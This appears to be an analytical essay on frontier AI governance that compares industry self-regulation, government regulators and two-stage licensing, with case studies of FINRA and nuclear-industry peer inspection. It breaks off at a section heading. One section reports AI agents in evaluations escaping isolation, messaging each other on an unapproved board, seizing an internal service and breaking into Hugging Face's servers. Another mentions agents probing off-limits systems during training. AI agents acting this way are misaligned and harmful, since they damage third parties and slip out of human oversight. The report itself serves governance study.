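# Self-regulatory organisations, government regulators and dual-gate licensing for frontier AI

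## The three designs and the points at which a frontier model can be stopped

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of abilities in such models that could do serious harm, including helping to make biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and deception that lets a model evade human control. The debate over governing frontier developers is about who should write their safety rules and who, if anyone, should be able to stop them.

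Most proposals build on one of three designs. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for the firms that fund it and disciplines those that break them. A government regulator is a public agency that sets or adopts rules under a statute and enforces them with legal penalties. Dual-gate licensing requires a developer to get approval at two points, called gates, before training a model and again before releasing it. The name "dual-gate licensing" is a descriptive label, not a settled term in the literature.

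The three designs have long records outside AI, in stockbroking, nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and medicines. Four questions make those records comparable with each other and with the current options for AI: who writes the standards, who enforces them, where the power to say no lies, and what the arrangement became once it was routine. The fourth question is needed because a charter or statute shows only how the first three were meant to be answered.

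### Industry bodies, voluntary and supervised

Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, used the term for arrangements ranging from private ones without any legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. Two self-regulatory bodies can therefore respond quite differently when a firm refuses to comply.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, is a voluntary industry body. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models while they are in use, argues that the weakness of such bodies is their limited legal reach. They can bind their members, but not a provider that stays out, a company that runs a model on its own machines, or anyone who modifies a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. The paper rates twelve control mechanisms, including customer identity checks and an off-switch, as "supporting" under self-regulation, because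 the large vendors already operate them and could agree on a shared minimum. It rates none as a main regulatory lever. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also criticises voluntary commitments because they leave developers to define safety, assess themselves against that definition and interpret the results.

A supervised SRO is an SRO whose rules and penalties a government agency must approve or can overturn. Emily Hammond, in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, calls this audited self-regulation, in which the industry has the power to issue binding law and a federal agency oversees how it does so. She distinguishes it from standards development organisations, which have no enforcement powers of their own but write technical standards that agencies often turn into law, and from the boards that license professions, mostly under US state law.

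A voluntary body can become a supervised one. American stock exchanges started as member-owned institutions with private rules, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, and a 1934 law then made them partners of federal regulators, responsible for policing their members. For AI, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight that would similarly begin with voluntary reviews and could later control access to the market, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported.

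Supporters of SROs argue that they are cost-efficient and draw on the practical experience of people in the industry. Opponents object that SROs have a conflict of interest because they regulate the members who fund them, and the CFA Institute's *Self-Regulation in Today's Securities Markets* treats this conflict as the centre of the dispute. Supervision is meant to address it, but Hammond doubts that it does so reliably. She found that the overseeing agencies defer to SROs, sometimes from habit and sometimes because the statute requires it, and that courts then defer to the agencies. It is therefore worth checking how often an SRO's supervisor has overruled it.

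### Regulators, licences and who holds the gate

Anderljung and colleagues described a government regulator that could publicly name frontier AI developers that break the rules, fine them or, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. To do this, the agency would also need powers such as the right to demand documents, inspect sites and order audits. These penalties come after a violation, whereas a licence requires the developer to show that it meets the standard before it acts.

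Their paper distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The first resembles drug regulation, where a company can sell a medicine only after proper testing. The second is rarer, but in the United States an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspection. The paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who were therefore advising on how strictly to regulate their own employers. A year later *Certified Safe* (2024) argued for serious consideration of such a licensing regime under the name "approval regulation".

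"Dual-gate" describes when a developer needs approval, while "SRO" and "government regulator" describe who is in charge, so the designs can easily be combined. A supervised SRO could examine models before release while an agency licensed the training. An agency could also control both gates but leave the checking to private parties, often employees of the firm under examination, a practice known as delegation. Or it could require no approval and rely on fines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block a release, which would be a government regulator with at least one gate. Much of the public debate treats an argument for licensing as an argument against an industry body, but a licensing system could include one.

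### Capture

Whoever controls the gate may come to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public, which political scientists and lawyers call regulatory capture (or capture). Capture can happen without bribery. For example, Anderljung and colleagues argue that an agency that understands the technology less well than the firms do has to rely on the firms' account of it, which weakens enforcement. Their suggested precautions include consulting independent experts, involving a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, rotating staff, and requiring former regulators to wait before working for a regulated company.

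Industry control of an SRO is, as Hammond puts it, "an intentional design choice", so the usual test for capture, which is whether industry has undue influence, is not very informative. She lists more specific problems that a self-regulating industry has reasons to cause, such as excluding the law's intended beneficiaries from decisions, treating its weaker members unfairly, and letting standards fall towards what the least careful firm will accept.

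Capture can also produce rules that are too strict. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process. Most start-ups and open-source developers don't, and Axios reported that critics feared safety rules would entrench the largest companies. A lenient decision doesn't prove capture, either. An agency with too few engineers may approve a product because it ran out of time, a problem it can fix by hiring more engineers.

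### From planning to later updates

A gate's effectiveness depends on when in a model's lifecycle it applies and on what the reviewer can know about the model by then.

At the planning stage, the developer chooses the data, computing power and precautions for a model that does not exist yet. Outsiders know only what the developer discloses or the law makes it report. Stopping a model costs least at this stage because the developer has not yet paid to train it, but there is little evidence about what the model will be able to do. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and Anderljung and colleagues could only hope that researchers would learn to predict them from a model's data and computing power. A first gate would therefore mostly test the developer, including whether it can secure the model against theft and whether it has assessed the risks beforehand.

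The training run is the computation that produces the model, and it can take months. Developers commonly save copies of the model during the run, and they or an outside examiner could test these before the run continues. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that national regimes may eventually need advance approval of training runs, audits of data centres and independent evaluations throughout training. An audit of a data centre might show that a large run is under way, but finding out what the model can do requires access to the model.

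Reinforcement learning usually follows, and it also counts as training. The model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which makes whatever it did more likely in future. This can change its behaviour a great deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes runs in May and June 2026 in which agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction) increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits, and training reinforced the habit. OpenAI measured the increase afterwards. An approval granted before the original training run could not have taken it into account, so a licence would have to treat each substantial round of reinforcement learning as a new run or attach lasting conditions.

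The next stage is internal use, when staff test the model and put it to work before anyone outside has it. The line between development and deployment is already blurred at this stage, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in arguing that a release licence might not be enough. Someone may steal the model. The developer may also never intend to release it, and may instead use it to make other products that it sells. Outsiders learn about this period when the developer invites them in, someone leaks information, the law requires a report, or damage occurs. Under a strict two-gate regime, the developer needs no permission for anything it does between the first approval and the second, unless the first came with conditions.

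Release is the point most visible to outsiders. Testers can examine the finished model, and a reviewer can refuse it or allow it only for some uses or customers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* claimed in April 2026 that no institution could compel a frontier developer to modify, delay or withdraw a deployment. That claim was out of date within months, because the US government intervened twice in the summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models. But stopping a release leaves many earlier decisions in place. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) described release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, after those about which training environments to use and which incidents to class as minor. It judged that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

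A model may need to be assessed again after release, because the developer can retrain it or give it new tools, and users find uses that nobody tested. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside examiners to assess proposed changes quickly, before they took effect. An order to withdraw a model can still work if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not once the weights are public. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

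### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and, in these tests, from each other. Most of the activity came from a research model that few OpenAI staff used and that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in a test version with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells. Greenblatt (2026) estimated that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

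Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates below come from OpenAI's account.

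| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet against restrictions and leave each other messages | An internal team at OpenAI sees instances of both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down; the leaders in charge of the response do not grasp that agents are communicating |
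| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI has not detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | The public learns of it, but not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

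On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI, which was running the attackers, knew that it was involved. People inside OpenAI had seen signs for about seven weeks, and at least once, on 27 June, someone considered stopping and decided against it. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

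Outside reviewers came in afterwards, on agreed terms. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which is unusually generous access. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted. They looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the May warnings, the adequacy of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so the public depends largely on OpenAI to learn who inside the company knew what. Officials with legal powers became involved in late August, when Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena and other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according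 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

The break-in would have been hard to prevent under any of the three designs, because the main model was never going to reach a release gate. Someone outside OpenAI would have had to learn of the signs in May or June, understand them better than the staff on call did, and have the authority to halt an internal evaluation before 11 July.

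## FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, not-for-profit organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. It writes rules for more than 3,200 brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The firms fund FINRA. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, so FINRA is a supervised SRO. Its record, which researchers and official inquiries have studied for decades, includes some large failures.

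### How membership became compulsory

The 1934 law that made stock exchanges responsible for policing their members did not cover dealers who traded directly with each other ("over the counter"). The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to these dealers by allowing them to form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's oversight. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the following year. In 2007 the NASD combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

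The SEC was supposed to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, its chairman in the late 1930s, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the SEC took a larger role as the SROs' performance fell short. In 1975 Congress made more of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to change the rules itself.

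Joining the NASD was legally voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive because members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other. From the 1960s the SEC regulated the remaining outsiders directly. Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 and generally required brokerage firms to join an SRO. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026), a lobbyist's article in the Washington Examiner, treats 1983 as the turning point in FINRA's history.

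Since then, a brokerage has had no practical way to escape a FINRA rule by resigning. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, considers this the model's main strength. He argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that companies can be careful without losing out to rivals when none of them can opt out. Compulsory membership also means that expulsion is likely to put a firm out of business. Alpine Securities, which faced expulsion, challenged FINRA's powers as unconstitutional.

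### Fees and the board

FINRA's budget summary (2026) projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion for the year. FINRA's income grows when the industry does well, because two of its main charges are a Trading Activity Fee, which rises with the number of shares traded, and a Gross Income Assessment, which rises with firms' revenue. In its annual report for 2025, FINRA (2026) recorded net income of $252.8 million, of which $222.2 million came from its investments. It also rebated to its members $100 million of the fees collected in 2025 and $50 million of those from 2024, according to Barnes in *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*.

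Some critics see a conflict of interest in FINRA spending the fines it imposes. This is a fairly small worry, because FINRA depends much more on members' fees and may spend fine money only on certain purposes. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts that year's fines at $74.2 million, about 5% of the $1.4 billion that Barnes says FINRA collected in fees.

FINRA's board has 22 seats, with ten for people from the industry, eleven for "public" governors and one for the chief executive. *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of FINRA's by-laws, requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small, mid-size and large firms voting separately. The board appoints the others, including every public governor, from candidates its nominating committee proposes.

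Public governors must have no material business relationship with a brokerage or an SRO, but they may have had one in the past. In August 2026 they included a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, and two former heads of the SEC division that oversees trading. People with this background understand what they are supervising, but they are not the outsiders that the word "public" suggests. The board's chairman, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, and member firms re-elected him to the board in July 2026.

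### One rule, from draft to approval

FINRA usually drafts a rule with advice from committees of industry members, publishes the draft for comment, revises it and files it with the SEC. The SEC then has to meet deadlines set by the Securities Exchange Act. Rule 4111, which FINRA wrote to deal with brokerages that have unusually bad records, went through the full procedure.

| Stage | Legal time limit | Rule 4111 |
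|---|---|---|
| FINRA asks for comments on a draft | None | May 2019 |
| FINRA files the rule with the SEC | None | November 2020 |
| SEC sends the proposal for publication | 15 days after filing | Published 4 December 2020 |
| SEC approves or rejects it, or opens longer proceedings | 45 days after publication, extendable to 90 | Proceedings opened in March 2021 |
| SEC makes a final decision | 180 days after publication, extendable to 240 | Approved 30 July 2021 |
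| Rule takes effect | None | January 2022 |

The SEC used almost all of its 240 days. If it had missed the final deadline, the rule would have been approved automatically. The law requires the SEC to approve any rule that is consistent with the Act, so it can't reject one just because it would have preferred a stricter rule. It can, however, write rules of its own.

Thomas's estimate that a wholesale revision often takes a few months is optimistic for a contested rule. This one took 32 months from the first public draft to its effective date, but more than half of that time passed before FINRA filed it, when no legal deadline applied.

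Minor changes are much quicker because they take effect when FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. FINRA can also set fees this way, as it did in April 2026 with two charges to pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in American markets.

The SEC also reviews proposals to relax rules. FINRA has proposed simplifying its requirements on brokers' activities outside their main jobs. On 1 May 2026, FINRA replied to public comments and amended the proposal, and the SEC opened longer proceedings the same day (FINRA, 2026). The public had until 27 May to comment again and until 10 June to respond to other people's comments.

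The SEC spent eight months examining the text of Rule 4111 before approving it, but FINRA restricted no firms under the rule in its first year. Each year FINRA counts events such as customer awards and disciplinary findings at every firm, along with brokers who came from firms it had expelled. It may label a firm "restricted" if the firm stands out from others of its size, and require it to set money aside or accept limits on its business. Fortune (2026) reported that SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms on securities disputes, found at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label. SLCG used public information and could not see what FINRA had learned in private. The rule also gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff.

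### From an examination to an appeal

Most enforcement cases begin as referrals from the FINRA staff who examine firms or monitor trading, according to FINRA's introduction to Eckert and Paredes (2026), *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*. A firm must hand over the documents and testimony that investigators request, and its employees lack the protection against self-incrimination they would have in a government criminal case. Before filing charges, staff usually describe them to the firm and give it 30 days to reply in writing. Many firms settle at this point. If a firm contests the charges, a FINRA hearing panel decides the case, and the losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. After that, the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

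A dispute over one broker's expenses shows how long the later stages can last. In 2006 John Saad, a regional director at a brokerage in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken and a phone he had bought for someone else. The NASD investigated after the brokerage dismissed him. FINRA filed charges in 2007, and its hearing panel barred him from the industry for life. FINRA's appeal council upheld the bar in 2009, and the SEC did the same in 2010.

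A federal appeals court sent the case back in 2013 because the SEC had not properly considered arguments for a lighter penalty. FINRA and the SEC upheld the bar again in 2015. The court sent the case back again in 2017, asking whether a lifetime bar was a punishment or a way to protect investors. The SEC upheld the bar a third time in 2019, and the court accepted that decision in 2020, thirteen years after the charges.

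The SEC's handling of Saad's case fits the pattern of deference that Hammond described, but the court twice demanded better reasons. We can't tell from one case how often the SEC overrules FINRA. On appeal, the SEC can cancel or reduce a FINRA penalty but can't increase it, and it never hears appeals about cases that FINRA chose not to bring. So if FINRA is too lenient, the SEC has to notice this through its own inspections and bring a case itself.

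### The Nasdaq dealers' missing quotes

In the early 1990s the NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. A dealer quotes a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and keeps the difference, called the spread. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition should have produced quotes ending in every eighth.

In *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz used 1991 data to compare 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks with similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. For 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8, which kept the spread at or above 25 cents, twice the minimum. Differences in trading activity and the other usual explanations for spreads did not account for the pattern. Christie and Schultz asked whether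 the dealers were tacitly colluding, but their data could not show an agreement.

Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper that year, Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. This made an innocent explanation harder to believe, because the companies themselves had not changed overnight. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits, without admitting wrongdoing.

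The SEC's August 1996 report concluded that the NASD had information about the dealers' pricing convention and failed to investigate it adequately. It also found that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD, including over discipline. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement, and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing bodies. It had already begun to separate its regulatory staff from the business of running Nasdaq.

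Thomas treats the episode as evidence that SROs can learn from scandals, and the reforms were substantial. But two academics found the pattern in trading data before the NASD or the SEC acted on it. When an SRO's most influential members are causing a problem, a supervisor that relies on the SRO for information may learn of it late.

### Madoff and Stanford

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, admitted that his investment business was a fraud. Clients believed their accounts held about $65 billion, but he had been paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud that proved to involve about $7 billion. His brokerage had sold certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua. FINRA had regulated both men's brokerages, and its board asked a committee to find out what its examiners had missed.

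The committee reported in September 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005. FINRA did not investigate the warnings properly, partly because staff doubted that certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities and so fell within their authority. On Madoff, the committee stressed that FINRA had no power to inspect investment advisers, but acknowledged that examiners had come across facts at his brokerage that deserved more questions. Lack of authority is a weaker defence for the years before 2006, when Madoff's firm was registered only as a broker-dealer, a type of firm FINRA does oversee.

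The SEC, a government regulator, also failed to catch Madoff. Its inspector general reported in August 2009 that it had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992. It had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never took the basic step of checking with an independent third party whether his trades had happened. The SEC's record on Stanford was arguably worse than FINRA's. SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected since 1997 that he was running a Ponzi scheme, but enforcement staff made no serious effort to pursue him until late 2005.

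The SEC also failed to catch Madoff's fraud, even though it had legal powers, no member firms to please and a written account from an outside analyst, Harry Markopolos, of why Madoff's returns were impossible. Industry influence over an SRO can't explain the SEC's failure. Inexperienced staff and narrow examinations are more likely explanations, and they could affect an AI regulator whether it is run by industry or government. FINRA later set up an office to handle whistleblowers' tips.

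### Brokers who offend again

Large frauds are rare, so they reveal little about ordinary supervision. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records on individual brokers to study essentially everyone registered as a financial adviser between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. Their definition of misconduct included regulatory penalties, criminal convictions, dismissals after allegations, and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award.

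About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Those with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. After an incident, roughly half of the advisers involved lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of advisers who left a firm without misconduct. Firms that hired offenders also tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff.

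Some of these records may be unfair, because a firm can settle a weak complaint to avoid legal costs, but random errors would not easily explain a fivefold difference in later misconduct. The study shows that FINRA held information that predicted misconduct and still allowed many brokers with such records to keep working with customers. It doesn't show that more brokers would behave well under a government regulator, because it had no comparable group to test.

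Customers can look up a broker's record on FINRA's free BrokerCheck website, but the broker can ask arbitrators to remove a complaint, which is called expungement. FINRA's rules allow this if the complaint is false or clearly mistaken, or if the broker was not involved. A 2013 study by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, found that in cases that ended in a settlement or an agreed award, arbitrators granted 89% of requests between January 2007 and mid-May 2009, and 97% between then and the end of 2011. A customer who has settled has little reason to attend and object, so arbitrators often heard only the broker's side.

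*Deleting Misconduct* (Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, 2021) tested whether the erased complaints would have helped investors. Brokers with an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If arbitrators had removed only false complaints, the rate for these brokers should have been much closer to the average. The figure is lower than the fivefold figure for brokers with misconduct on record, so arbitrators may have been separating weak complaints from strong ones to some extent, although the two studies used different samples. FINRA tightened the process in 2023, and many requests now need a unanimous decision from three specially trained arbitrators. State regulators can also object.

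### Penalties, examinations and cost

FINRA nevertheless disciplines hundreds of people and firms every year. The figures below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Restitution to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
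| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

FINRA barred 182 people from their profession in a year, which a voluntary association could hardly do. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024. Total monetary sanctions rose by 77% to $154 million. However, Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* notes that fines would have fallen by 15% without a single $26 million fine against the brokerage Robinhood. Robinhood's chief legal officer now sits on FINRA's board.

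InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) links the latest fall in cases to the Trump administration's preference for lighter regulation, but notes that cases have been falling for a decade. The number of brokerages has also fallen, from about 5,000 in 2007. Cases could be falling because firms are behaving better, because there are fewer firms or because the regulator is more lenient, and the totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

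FINRA compares best with direct government supervision in how often it examines firms. It has traditionally examined every firm at least once every four years, which for 3,200 firms means at least 800 routine examinations a year. Investment advisers do similar work but have no SRO, so the SEC examines those registered with it. An SEC staff study in January 2011 found that the average adviser could expect an examination less than once every 11 years, because the number of advisers had outgrown the SEC's staff. The SEC later raised the rate to about 15% of advisers a year, or roughly one examination every seven years. FINRA is now lengthening the cycle for some firms from four years to six, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*.

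Supporters also point out that the industry, not the taxpayer, pays for FINRA, although fees on securities transactions offset the SEC's budget too. The important difference is that Congress decides each year how much the SEC may spend, whereas FINRA's board sets FINRA's budget. This lets FINRA hire examiners when Congress would not pay for them, but it also lets a board with ten industry governors decide how much supervision the industry gets.

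### The argument in 2026

FINRA has tried over the past year to be easier on its members. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, said in March 2026 that it had halved its requests for firms' daily trading records and cut another kind of trading-data request by 70%, according to Katten's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On ‘FINRA Forward’*. It also settles more problems informally. One programme alerts firms to suspicious patterns or technical faults so they can fix them without a disciplinary case. In 2025, firms resolved 602 alerts from three new types of check.

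Eckert and Paredes, a law professor and a former SEC commissioner, reviewed FINRA's enforcement programme at its request. They praised it and recommended that FINRA stop treating case numbers and fines as the main signs of success, because a quick repair may help investors more than a long prosecution. That is reasonable, but outsiders then need another way to tell whether enforcement works, and Eckert and Paredes suggested that FINRA look for additional measures. They said their advice rested on interviews and personal judgement, not on an audit or an analysis of cases, so their praise is weak evidence about how well FINRA catches misconduct.

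At congressional hearings in March, lawmakers questioned whether FINRA had a right to exist, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026). At FINRA's annual conference in May, SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended SROs as "a very important part" of the regulatory structure, and Michael Selig, who chairs the futures regulator, argued that markets are too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone. Both run agencies that would have to find staff for the work if SROs disappeared, so they have relevant experience but also a reason to want SROs to continue. Thomas adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and concluded that the expertise, flexibility and lower cost of self-regulation outweigh the risk of capture.

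Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, draws a more cautious lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he accepts that SROs can have a role but worries about a system that protects a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. He would make self-regulation "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" (quoted in Roosevelt Institute, *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026).

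Steele and the defenders disagree more about how much the government should do itself than about whether FINRA should exist. The SEC can already inspect brokerages and bring its own cases, so the government could strengthen public oversight without abolishing FINRA. Congress would have to pay for enough SEC examiners to check FINRA's work independently, and the long gaps between examinations of investment advisers suggest that it may not.

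## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

The law requires brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, but the owners of American nuclear power stations and the larger chemical makers set up their own programmes without being legally required to, each after an accident that turned the public against the whole industry. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and by the end of the year the nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The chemical makers' trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care.

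INPO has the better reputation of the two. The record supports only part of the usual explanation, which is that its members faced real sanctions and knew that an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

### How INPO works

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that obeying government rules would not by itself make a nuclear plant safe, and that the industry should also set and police its own "standards of excellence". The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes these standards, which go beyond what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants, requires. INPO also accredits training, shares lessons from faults and near-accidents, and helps struggling plants.

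INPO's main tool is peer inspection. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches operators at work, interviews managers and examines how well head office supports the plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

The chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. Attendance is compulsory, and the heads of poorly rated plants have to explain what went wrong and how they will fix it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. If a plant's managers resist INPO's advice, INPO takes the matter to the chief executive. Industry executives sit on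 INPO's board but have rarely overruled its staff. By contrast, dealers had a great deal of influence over the NASD's discipline in the early 1990s.

A poor grade can also raise an operator's insurance premiums. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The operators also share financial risk under federal law, which requires every reactor operator to contribute to compensation if an accident at any American plant exceeds that plant's own liability insurance.

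INPO keeps its reports and grades from the public, on the grounds that plant staff would otherwise be less frank with inspectors. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader spent nine years suing for copies held by the NRC before losing in 1993. In 1985 a panel of industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. NRC staff can read INPO's reports and compare its findings with their own, but the public cannot check whether INPO grades strictly.

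This secrecy also limits what researchers know. The main history of INPO's early years is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees obtained INPO documents through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that runs reactors and is subject to freedom-of-information law.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's best-known success was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO inspectors reported "clear evidence of declining performance" there and described the problems as longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping and playing video games on duty.

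Early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner, and blamed senior management. The company's president and chairman soon left, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new managers.

INPO had identified the decline more than two years before the NRC acted, but it could not shut down the reactors, and its private criticism did not fix the plant's problems in that time. It helped to remove executives whom a government agency might have hesitated to challenge, but they left only after the NRC's order had made their failure public and expensive.

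Both INPO and the NRC failed to catch corrosion in time at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. The corrosion had probably gone on for at least four years, so at INPO's usual pace its teams would have visited during that time. One clue, which an industry official later described to a Senate hearing, was that staff had been changing air filters every week instead of every month.

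Engineers across the industry had assumed that boric acid on a hot vessel lid would dry out and do little harm. Peer inspectors bring expertise, but they may also share the mistaken assumptions of the people they inspect.

The NRC also missed the corrosion, although it had inspectors stationed at the plant. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that the company could look for cracks in the lid, but the agency let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made this decision partly to spare the owner expense. INPO responded to the incident by publishing principles for a "safety culture" in 2004, and began to assess plants against them.

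### Whether INPO made plants safer

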